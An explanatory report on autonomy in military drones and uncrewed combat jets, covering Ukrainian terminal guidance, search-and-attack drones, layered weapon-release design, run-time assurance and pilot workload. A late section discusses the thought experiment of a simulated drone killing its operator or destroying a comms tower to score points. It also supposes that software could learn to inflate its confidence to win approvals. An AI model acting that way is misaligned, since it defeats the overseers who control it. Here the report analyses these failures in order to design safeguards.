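The simplest form of terminal guidance follows an object that the pilot has chosen. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for this, with a camera and a small computer, for $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot spotted a moving truck and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took control. One algorithm tracked the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline as it moved.

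VGI-9 requires the pilot to enter a PIN before each mission to activate the targeting function, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use that function. Like the code lock on a nuclear weapon, the PIN doesn't restrict what an authorised user can attack.

A harder task is to find the chosen object again after losing sight of it. Basic trackers follow a patch of pixels and lose a truck when it drives into shadow. Newer software recognises the truck and resumes tracking it when it comes out. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test of this over a much longer flight. A V-BAT photographed a civilian car, the practice target, from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which used them to search for the car. Rain blurred the D4's camera and it strayed off course for some 20 minutes, but it corrected itself and reached the car without help.

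In a search, the operator gives the drone an area and a description, such as "tanks", and the software attacks an object that fits.

| Function | Who picks the object | Typical mistake | Type of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | The pilot, on video | The tracker slips onto something next to the target | Semi-autonomous |
| Finding again | The pilot, but software judges whether it is the same object | The software settles on a lookalike | Semi-autonomous if the match is reliable |
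| Searching | Software, from a description | The software picks something people would have spared | Autonomous |

A drone that searches for a target after losing its link is autonomous, because its software selects the target. If it only keeps following the truck its pilot selected, it is semi-autonomous. A drone with a working link is also autonomous if it selects and attacks a truck by itself, even if a person is supervising and can intervene.

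When a drone loses sight of its target and searches for it again, it may select a different one. Suppose a truck moving at 15 metres a second disappears behind trees for 10 seconds. It may reappear anywhere along 150 metres of road, and if it belongs to a convoy with a truck every 50 metres, the drone's camera may show three others there. The software may then hit a vehicle the pilot did not choose, which is a serious problem if that vehicle is an ambulance but hardly matters if the whole convoy is military.

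Recognition software can also lock onto a target that the pilot can't make out, and if he accepts it, he approves the attack without being able to check the target. According to CSIS, the software can lock on at an average of about 1 kilometre in combat. At that distance, a 7-metre truck fills about two pixels in the image from a basic camera that has a 90-degree view and is 640 pixels wide. The software may have a better camera than the one that feeds the pilot's screen, so it may recognise a target that he can't.

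### Do the modules work as well as their makers claim?

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a Ukrainian attack on warehouses where a Russian drone crew was thought to be hiding. Jamming brought down two ordinary drones. A third crew then sent a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance, and locked it onto a warehouse wall. The Bumblebee lost its link near the ground but still hit the wall. Nobody knows whether the attack hurt any Russians.

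The reported hit rates come mainly from people who make or use these systems. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. The CSIS study puts the rate with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80%. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told The Kyiv Independent that his products had raised one brigade's rate from 20% to 80%, but called the results preliminary.

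These comparisons are not controlled, and a brigade may save its guided drones for good weather or easy targets. A hit is also weaker evidence of success than it seems, because the software usually guides the drone to a tank but not necessarily to a spot where the explosion would destroy it. Kateryna Bondar, who researches military AI at CSIS, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

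A crew whose drones hit 12% of the time needs about eight drones per hit, and a crew with a 75% hit rate needs about 1.3. These figures are at least consistent with CSIS's report that guidance cut the number of drones per target from eight or nine to one or two. The benefit is much smaller for a skilled pilot with a 40% hit rate, who already needs only 2.5 drones per hit.

Armies have reason to buy the modules even if the claims are badly exaggerated. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and a module adds $70. At a 12% hit rate, each hit costs about $4,200 without the module. With the module, a hit would cost $760 at a 75% hit rate, but the module would pay for itself even at 14%.

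The number of drones with terminal guidance is hard to estimate. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only 10,000 of them, about 0.5%, definitely used AI guidance. A Pentagon official quoted in NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* expected Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million small FPV attack drones in 2026. If 1% of those had guidance, that would be 60,000 to 70,000 drones.

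The true share may be well above 1%. The Kyiv Independent calls AI "fairly standard issue" in FPV drones, mostly as terminal guidance. But in *Lethal algorithms*, the weapons technology expert McAuliffe cites reports that drones with such features are a small percentage of the total. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI. Units can also fit modules to drones that the government bought without them.

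### Search-and-attack drones in Ukraine

In March 2025, CSIS found no weapon in Ukraine that located, selected and attacked targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise found that drones with machine-learning features generally needed an operator to identify the target. Some evidence now suggests that Russia has gone further. According to McAuliffe, Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer running targeting software in Russia's V2U drone, and versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator.

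The best-documented case is an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drone was fully autonomous. The drone, a cheap fixed-wing Molniya, flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the drone that struck was not encrypted, so the experts could read its stored pictures of the terrain and, they said, code showing which kinds of targets it had been trained to attack.

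The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but they don't prove that software chose the target, since a drone flying to stored coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The claim that software chose the target depends on the code, which the public knows only from Ukrainian officials' descriptions. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered computers were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

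It is also debatable whether the drone was autonomous in the strict sense. Operators reportedly sent it to a particular petrol station, where the software was supposed to find a propane tank. If the station was the target, the software chose only where to hit it, but if the software would also have attacked a propane tank in a nearby yard, it was selecting targets. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded near the station. The three people seem to have died because operators aimed a weapon at a petrol station and it crashed, not because the software mistook them for something else.

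Ukraine's own claims are less well supported. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), citing New Scientist, reports an older claim by the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi that drones near Bakhmut lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them. His team later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there, but Bakhmut was among the most heavily shelled places in the war, so these finds do not show that the drones were responsible. McAuliffe notes reports that the drones were pre-programmed; if so, they may not have selected their own targets.

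By October 2026, search-and-attack drones were often tested but probably not yet in mass use. The expert interviewed in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) said that Ukrainians came across a new Russian autonomous device every two or three weeks, and he expected Russia to scale up quickly once it had a stable design. He thinks people should make the final decision to attack, but that nobody can stop the technology because Russia will develop it regardless of any agreement. That is a good reason to prepare defences against such drones but a weaker reason to copy them, because a Ukrainian drone that picks the wrong target near the front may well hit Ukrainians.

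### Fedorov's "Army of Robots"

President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July 2026. On 26 September Fedorov announced the "Army of Robots", a private initiative that will invest in companies, develop technology and test it with troops. He told Military Times (*Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*, 2026) that he wanted a first battlefield result from a humanoid-like robot within six months, and an assault within a year in which robots do the most dangerous work with no infantry beside them. The initiative's priorities also include AI strike drones and missiles.

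The initiative's publicity is inconsistent about who would be in control. NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026) reports that the initiative's website calls for "full autonomy", while the voiceover in its launch video promises that people will control the systems from a safe distance. The video was AI-generated and mostly showed robots that Ukraine does not yet use in combat.

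Ukraine's existing ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026. A person almost always controlled them, usually over Starlink. Earlier that year, Zelensky announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". Fedorov's first two goals could be met with remote control, so reaching them would be little evidence of progress towards robots that choose their own targets.

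### The Harpy: an older autonomous weapon

Israel developed the Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, in the 1980s. Its crew programs a search area before launch. The Harpy flies there and circles, sometimes for hours, searching for radar signals that match a stored list. When it detects one, it dives at the source and explodes. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself.

Nobody approves each radar the Harpy attacks, so it is an autonomous weapon by the definition used here. It has caused less alarm than camera-guided drones, mainly because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. The enemy can hide from the Harpy by switching the radar off, but the attacker's aircraft can then fly past. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a camera that lets an operator choose the target and call off the attack.

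### What the UN report on the Kargu-2 established

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described attacks in 2020 on the retreating forces of Khalifa Haftar, a Libyan commander. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, among the weapons used. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon, and many news outlets concluded that a drone had hunted people down by itself for the first time.

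The panel wrote that such weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The word "find" suggests a search, but the panel gave no technical evidence that the Kargu-2s in Libya had searched for their targets. Attacking without data connectivity doesn't show that they had, because a drone can also follow a truck its pilot has already chosen without a data link.

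The report is even less clear about what happened. It said that troops and convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by larger armed drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, without saying which weapon made which attack. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating by itself. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. This statement is not conclusive, because STM had an interest in making it and had also advertised the drone's autonomous features. Although the report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, it is weak evidence that one selected and attacked a person there by itself.

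### Twenty seconds or half an hour without an abort

Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a truck, and jamming cuts the link when the drone is 500 metres away and flying at 25 metres a second. Nobody can abort the attack in the 20 seconds before the drone arrives. CSIS reports that FPV signals can lag by two to three seconds. With a lag that long, the pilot could not have reacted to anything that appeared in the last 50 to 75 metres, even with a working link.

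If someone passes the truck every ten minutes on average, the chance that a person arrives during those 20 seconds is about 1 in 30. Armies already accept similar risks with artillery, because a shell fired from 15 kilometres away is in the air for more than 20 seconds.

Now suppose that the drone loses its link on entering an area of 10 by 10 kilometres and searches it for 30 minutes.

| | Locked onto a truck | Searching an area |
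|---|---|---|
| Time without an abort | 20 seconds | 1,800 seconds |
| Distance the drone flies | 500 metres | 45 kilometres |
| Distance a pedestrian can walk | 28 metres | 2.5 kilometres |
| Distance a car can drive at 50 kilometres an hour | 280 metres | 25 kilometres |
| What a person last saw | The truck itself | A map and earlier pictures of the area |

The search lasts 90 times as long, but the number of objects the drone examines makes a bigger difference. If its software can recognise vehicles up to a kilometre away on either side, it can cover about 90 of the 100 square kilometres. Suppose it sees 200 civilian vehicles and 5 military trucks, mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for military trucks and recognises 80% of the real trucks. On average, it would identify 2 civilian vehicles and 4 military trucks as targets. If it attacks the first target it identifies, it has about a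 1 in 3 chance of hitting civilians. If the military trucks have left before it arrives, it has an 87% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle.

The Patriot batteries in Iraq had the same problem, with many harmless objects and few real targets. A pilot who locks onto one truck avoids most of this problem because he has already looked at the truck and ruled out everything around it.

### Limits that people can set before launch

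Designers can limit what a searching drone may attack, where, and for how long, and can make it self-destruct if it finds no target. Law or policy may require these limits, but how much they protect people depends on how well they are engineered.

Limiting a drone to a narrow type of target reduces mistakes. If the drone in the example looked for tanks and mistook only 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles for one, the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle would fall from 87% to 2%. But the enemy can respond by using inflatable tanks, as both sides in Ukraine do, or by moving supplies in ordinary vans. The military using the drone may then widen the target type to include vans. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian recognition software ZIR can already identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks.

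The description also leaves out much of what a person would want to know. A propane tank fits the same description whether it supplies an army or a petrol station. Bondar says that the software can tell a military tank from a human, but that nobody has worked out how to tell a soldier from a civilian. The software would also have to recognise a surrendering soldier.

Searching a smaller area reduces the risk of attacking a civilian vehicle because fewer are in it. An area of 2 by 2 kilometres would contain about 8 civilian vehicles instead of 200. With the original 1% error rate, this would cut the chance of attacking one from 87% to 8% when no military trucks are there. But the operators would have to know the trucks' position to within about a kilometre, in which case they may not need a drone that searches.

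The drone also has to determine its position. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and the drone's inertial navigation has an error of 2% of the distance flown, the drone could be 900 metres off after 45 kilometres. To keep it inside a square 10 kilometres on a side, the designers would have to program a square 8.2 kilometres on a side, which has about a third less area. Comparing the ground with stored pictures can correct the error, but rain can interfere, as it did on the D4's test flight. The D4 spent 20 minutes off course, long enough for a drone flying at 25 metres a second to travel 30 kilometres.

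A time limit is the most reliable of these measures because an onboard clock needs no outside signal, and a small drone's battery also limits how long it can fly. But people may start the clock too late. If scouts photographed the area an hour before launch and the drone takes 20 minutes to get there, the information is 80 minutes old when a 30-minute search begins. Designers could instead set the clock to expire a fixed time after the last photograph, so that a delay before launch would shorten the search.

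Self-destruction stops a lost drone from attacking later and keeps the enemy from studying it. The explosion can hurt people, so the drone should first fly to empty ground, which depends on navigation. The mechanism can also fail. If it failed in 5% of 1,000 drones that found no target, 50 would land with live explosives, and soldiers or children might pick them up. Ukrainian experts learned much of what they know about Russia's autonomous drones from ones that failed to explode.

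A navigation error can defeat several of these measures at once. It can take the drone outside its assigned area, make it self-destruct in the wrong place, and bring it over a town where many more objects resemble its target. The timer would still work, but at 25 metres a second the drone could fly another 15 kilometres in its last ten minutes.

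## Uncrewed combat aircraft: keeping weapon release apart from mission software

Jet-powered drones have more room for safety equipment than attack drones that cost a few hundred dollars. They can carry several computers, so designers can separate the software that plans an attack from the circuits that release a missile. The US Air Force says people decide whether to release weapons from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly beside crewed fighters and carry extra sensors and missiles for them. General Atomics builds one prototype, the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril builds another, the YFQ-44A Fury.

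The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. Good design can stop a missile from leaving the aircraft without the operator's consent, but it is much harder to make sure that the operator is consenting to an attack on the right target.

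### From the mission software to the missile

A CCA's flight software keeps it stable and carries out turns and climbs. Its mission autonomy software determines how it carries out its task. Given an order to patrol an area, the mission autonomy might plan the route, direct the aircraft towards an unknown one and propose an attack. The two sets of software exchange messages in a standard format set by the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which the government owns.

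| Layer | Job | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mission autonomy | Plans the route and proposes attacks | It labels a friendly aircraft hostile |
| Reference architecture | Standardises messages between programs | Two programs read the same height in different units |
| Flight software | Flies the aircraft within its limits | The aircraft stalls in a tight turn |
| Weapon-release path | Passes on the operator's consent and releases the weapon | A missile leaves without consent |

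Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes how the work is divided. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed the standard interfaces, some reference code and a kit for writing software. Specialist companies write the mission autonomy software, and the aircraft makers integrate it with the flight software. In February 2026 General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A with mission software from Collins Aerospace, while Anduril's YFQ-44A received software from Shield AI.

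The Air Force's main reason for this arrangement is commercial. It wants to avoid depending on one supplier, as its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* explains. If a software company restricted what its product could do, as Anthropic did, the Air Force could load a competitor's. The separation also helps with safety, because engineers can replace the mission software without rewriting the flight-control software.

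The Air Force has described the principle of human consent but not the circuits that enforce it. A well-separated design might work like this:

1. The mission software proposes an attack on track 17 and sends the operator the data it has on that object.
2. The operator decides to attack and sends a digitally signed consent that names the track, the weapon and an expiry time.
3. A separate weapons computer checks the signature, the track number and the time.
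4. The same computer checks that the aircraft is inside the permitted area, at a safe speed for release and, if the missile is in an internal bay, that the doors are open.
5. The computer then powers the release circuit, and the missile leaves.

The separation works only if the mission software cannot activate the release circuit without the operator's consent. If the software can send the final release command itself, or read the key used to sign the consent, a software fault can bypass the operator.

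The YFQ-44A's first missile firing, in July 2026, followed a similar order. Anduril's software received the target data, then a human operator authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), which relays a report in Air & Space Forces Magazine. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, said such tests show that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

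Whether the weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on those parameters. If the pilot chooses track 17 and the software only times the release, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the pilot permits an attack on any hostile aircraft in a given block of airspace for the next ten minutes, the software selects the target, so the weapon is autonomous even though the pilot consented. The Air Force's promise fits the first arrangement better, but White's phrase could cover both.

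### How a lower layer can override a command

Engineers cannot test a complicated program in every situation it might encounter, but they can place a simpler program between it and the aircraft's controls. This method is called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that checks whether the aircraft is about to violate a safety limit, a backup controller that continuously calculates a safe manoeuvre, and decision logic that selects which program's commands reach the aircraft. One such system, Auto GCAS, predicts when a fighter is about to hit the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls up.

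A sudden switch to a backup manoeuvre can ruin what the pilot or software was doing. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) developed a gentler method that blends the backup commands with those from the pilot or software. It starts with a safety function h(x), where x is the aircraft's state, including its position and speed. If the aircraft must not cross a boundary, h can be the remaining distance to it.

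A positive distance isn't enough, because a fast jet can't turn on the spot. The program therefore predicts the path φ the aircraft would follow if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and finds the smallest margin along that path over the next T seconds:

$$h_I(x)=\min\left\{\min_{0\le\theta\le T}h(\varphi(\theta,x)),\;h_b(\varphi(T,x))\right\}$$

The second term checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the aircraft can safely maintain, such as a steady circle inside the boundary. As long as h_I is not negative, the aircraft still has a safe way out. The program then combines the desired command u_d with the backup command u_b, which in its simplest form is:

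$$u=(1-\lambda)u_d+\lambda u_b$$

Far from the limit, λ is 0 and the desired command passes unchanged. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1, where the backup manoeuvre fully replaces the desired command.

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a boundary at 200 metres a second, and its backup manoeuvre is a level turn at 4 g. The turn has a radius of about 1,050 metres, and rolling into it might take a second, or another 200 metres. At 3 kilometres from the boundary, the margin h_I is about 1,750 metres, so the mission software's flight commands are unrestricted. At 1,250 metres, the margin is zero and the turn has to begin. At 300 metres a second, the drone would have to begin turning almost 2.7 kilometres away, so a fixed warning distance would be too short for a fast drone or needlessly restrictive for a slow one.

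Singletary and colleagues tested the method in 14 scenarios over five flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force, and the program kept the aircraft within them every time. These results support the method but don't show how it would handle learned software in flight. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), applied a similar check to a neural network, but only in simulation.

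Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes an April 2026 Air Force test programme named HAVE HOLIDAYS. The programme put another company's autonomous software on the X-62A and tested safety rules meant to keep such software within limits set by the user. Kohler doesn't say how many violations were attempted or how many the rules stopped.

### What the lower layers cannot check

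Run-time checks work well for limits that engineers can measure, such as height or distance. Hostility can't be measured this way, and criteria based on an aircraft's speed and path are a poor substitute, as the loss of the British Tornado to a Patriot showed.

| Command from the mission software | What a lower layer can check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Descend | Predicted height against the minimum | The stored terrain map is wrong |
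| Fly north | Predicted position against the boundary | A false navigation signal shifts the position |
| Release a missile | Whether a valid consent exists | Someone has stolen the signing key |
| Attack track 17 | Whether the consent names track 17 | Track 17 is a friendly aircraft |

The track number can also lead to an attack on the wrong aircraft after a correct decision. If two aircraft pass close to each other on the radar, the software may swap their track numbers. The weapons computer could then apply an operator's consent to attack an enemy bomber to an airliner. Designers can reduce this risk by including the target's position and course in the consent, and by blocking the release if the track jumps or comes too close to another. These measures wouldn't help if the track had the wrong label from the start.

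A second recognition program could check the first. If each wrongly labels 1 friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile and their errors are independent, both will mislabel 1 in 10,000. But two programs trained on similar data will probably make similar mistakes. If half of their errors coincide, both will mislabel 1 in 200. Requiring both programs to agree also blocks some justified attacks. If each fails to recognise 5% of real enemies, again independently, the requirement will block nearly 10% of attacks on real enemies.

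That leaves the operator as the main check on the target's identity. A fighter pilot with her own radar picture may notice a mistake by the drone's software, but an operator who sees only a symbol drawn by that software has no independent evidence, however long she takes. The operator therefore needs a separate source of information about the target as well as a separate release circuit.

### The X-62A trials of learned software

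The X-62A is a two-seat aircraft with computers that can imitate other aircraft or let experimental software fly it. In December 2022, developers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, uploaded software that had learned air combat in simulators and tested it in flight over several days. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the flights demonstrated that AI could control a full-size fighter.

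DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose passes, with the jets flying within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

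Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off but never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. A human could have done very little in the last second before a collision, so the team also had to rely on rules that kept the jets apart. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines a similar combination for formation flights under neural-network control. A run-time check comes first, then automatic safety trips that disconnect the experimental software, and finally a safety pilot. The plan also limited the tests to good visibility and a set range of altitudes. A CCA has no safety pilot on board and may have to fight in bad weather.

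The lack of takeovers is encouraging but is only weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software, the true rate of takeovers could have been as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The team kept changing the software between flights, so the last version flew fewer than 21 times.

The officials did not disclose who won the dogfights, according to The Washington Times (2024). In an earlier simulator contest, an AI program had beaten a human pilot in all five matches, but it had not been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how a program that had to follow those rules would perform.

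*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed several other gaps in the X-62A trials. The aircraft did not use real-world sensors, face jamming or other interference, or fight uncooperative opponents, and it flew only air-to-air missions.

Tests that ended in April 2026 filled the first gap. The X-62A carried a pod that detects heat from other aircraft, and its software used the live data to intercept a crewed T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin (2026), which built the pod and the software, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. In the earlier dogfights, humans locked onto the target and the AI flew the aircraft. In these tests the AI did both, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The article doesn't mention any failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the 27 intercepts.

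Locking onto a target brings the software closer to the decision to release a weapon. But it can't tell from heat alone whose aircraft it has found, and the T-38 was there for it to find. The tests measured whether the software could follow an aircraft, not how often it would choose the wrong one when friendly jets and airliners were also in the sky. The Air Force expected to finish installing a new radar by the end of 2026 and resume testing early in 2027 with more elaborate tests.

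### Missile firings and production orders

By December 2026, four uncrewed jets had fired air-to-air missiles in publicly announced tests. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) compares the American firings with earlier ones by Turkey's Kizilelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat.

| Aircraft | Firing | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma | November 2025 | A jet-powered target drone |
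| MQ-28 Ghost Bat | December 2025 | A jet-powered target drone |
| YFQ-44A Fury | 15 July 2026 | A digital target |
| YFQ-42A Vengeance | Announced 30 November 2026 | A digital target |

The target was digital, so the missile had nothing physical to hit. Such a test can show that the consent reaches the aircraft and that the missile separates cleanly. The YFQ-42A's shot was harder in one respect because the missile came out of an internal bay, a feature that helps a stealthy aircraft stay hidden. Neither American firing tested whether the aircraft's own sensors could find and identify an enemy.

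The Turkish and Australian aircraft destroyed real objects, but on test ranges where everyone knew which object was the target. In the Australian test, a crewed fighter tracked the target and shared the data, and an operator aboard a radar plane, who did not also have to fly a fighter, authorised the MQ-28 to fire. This arrangement needs working links between three aircraft, and an enemy could jam any of those links.

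The US Air Force awarded production contracts for both models on 17 June 2026, four weeks before the YFQ-44A first fired a missile. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). In September it set a target of at least 500 by 2032. It asked Congress for about $2.4 billion for CCA procurement and development in fiscal 2027.

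The Air Force has not yet chosen the main mission software. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing to supply it in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to name a primary provider by summer 2027. A company receives its full licence fee only if its software provides a useful combat capability.

Buying the aircraft before the software is reasonable if the layers are separate. Engineers can test the flight software and the release circuit now and keep most of the results when the mission software changes. But they can't carry over evidence about target recognition from one company's program to another's, because each new version may make different mistakes, even on an aircraft that has already fired missiles safely.

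### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a story about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites. In the story, a human operator sometimes told the drone not to attack, and it killed him in the simulation because his orders kept it from earning points. After its trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose points, it destroyed the communications tower that carried his orders.

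News outlets around the world reported this as a real Air Force simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. The scenario was a thought experiment that the Air Force had never run, though he still thought the outcome was plausible.

If the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each and the operator forbids attacks on three, obeying him earns 70 points. Killing him and attacking all ten earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing him reduces that to 50, which is less than the drone would earn by obeying. But destroying the tower and attacking all ten still earns 100 unless the trainers penalise that too.

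Software can behave like this without malice, but only if it can learn or work out the plan. A program that learns by trial and error would need a simulation in which attacking the operator or the tower let it score more points. An air-combat program trained only on the movements of two jets would have no operator to attack. A general-purpose model capable of planning might work it out without having tried it.

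The layered design would block the imagined attack if every weapon release required positive consent. Hamilton's drone could attack unless someone told it not to, so cutting the link let it proceed. A drone that can fire only after someone consents gains nothing by destroying the tower, because no further consent can arrive. It would also need consent to fire the missile at the tower. The drone could still try to ram the tower, so the flight software would need a separate check against collisions.

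The design offers less protection against software that misleads the operator. If training rewards completed attacks, and operators approve more of them when the software reports high confidence, the software may learn to overstate its confidence. The operator's signature would be genuine and the aircraft would stay within its limits, so no lower layer would block the attack. Testers could look for this by checking how many of the tracks labelled hostile with 95% confidence were in fact hostile. If only 80% were, the software was giving operators inflated confidence figures.

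Jamming the link would also stop such a drone from attacking. The Air Force still has to find out how its drones perform under electronic interference and when they can't receive instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*. Commanders could let the operator consent before the drone enters the jammed area. But broad advance consent would bring back the weakness in Hamilton's story, because the drone could attack unless it received an order to stop.

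### Can one pilot supervise several aircraft?

The Air Force plans to pair two collaborative combat aircraft with each fighter, and testing suggests that pilots might command more, according to Military Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026). The published trials show that pilots can give orders to uncrewed aircraft, but provide much less evidence that pilots can check several proposed attacks while flying and fighting.

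In a simulator, Navy F-35 pilots used touchscreen tablets to control several CCA at once and attacked targets alongside them (Fletcher, 2026, *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*). In 2025, Air Force pilots flew with two real Valkyrie drones in Florida. Neither exercise came with published figures on how often the pilots approved a wrong target or missed a threat to their own aircraft.

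In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone. A company executive admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. A second test in February 2026 replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22 and a new pilot interface. BAE Systems is instead trying a prototype helmet that shows information about the drones on the visor.

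A year after the first tablet test, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the air. The pilot gave broad tactical commands, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat. The test involved only one drone, and the Air Force did not disclose the tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

Broad commands remove much of the work of flying, since the pilot no longer steers each drone, but they don't shorten the time she needs to judge a target. Suppose she can spare 20 seconds a minute for her drones and needs 15 seconds to check a proposed attack. If each drone proposes an attack every two minutes, it takes up 7.5 seconds of her time per minute, so she can keep up with two drones but not three.

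The average is also too optimistic, because the proposals won't arrive at even intervals. When an enemy formation appears, all the drones may send theirs at once. Even if the pilot drops everything else, she needs 30 seconds to check two proposals and 90 seconds to check six. Two jets flying towards each other at 300 metres a second each would close by 18 kilometres in 30 seconds and 54 kilometres in 90.

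She could save time by approving each attack after a glance, but that risks automation bias. She could also approve a whole class of targets in advance, but then the software would select them. A better shortcut is to mark four particular aircraft and approve all four attacks together. She would still have chosen every target, although she might have looked at each one only briefly. The Air Force could also have someone on another aircraft give consent, as the Australians did.

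A useful trial would mix friendly aircraft into the proposed targets and measure how often pilots supervising one, two, four and six drones approve a wrong target. If wrong approvals rose sharply between two and four drones, the Air Force would know where to set the limit, which it can't learn from counting how many drones a pilot can keep in the air.

### Pressure to field autonomous weapons quickly

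On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the American military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the start date for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It also set a deadline of 7 January for sending President Trump a candidate for commander.

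The president can create the command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law. The services would probably keep most of the money and buy most of the weapons, so the Air Force would keep CCA, but the project adds to the pressure for speed. The Army has already ordered its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, among other systems, for use by fiscal 2028.

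Hegseth named the project after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in armour. He expects cheap, mass-produced drones to do the same to expensive modern weapons. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want the military to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a weapon than it cost to build.

They also argue that their method would test weapons more honestly. In a letter of 19 October, quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that the military would use the results of competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. New systems "will not be declared ready on paper", and commanders would have to be able to use them in combat. They want robotics companies to work directly with military units, and commanders in Europe and the Pacific to choose different mixes of weapons.

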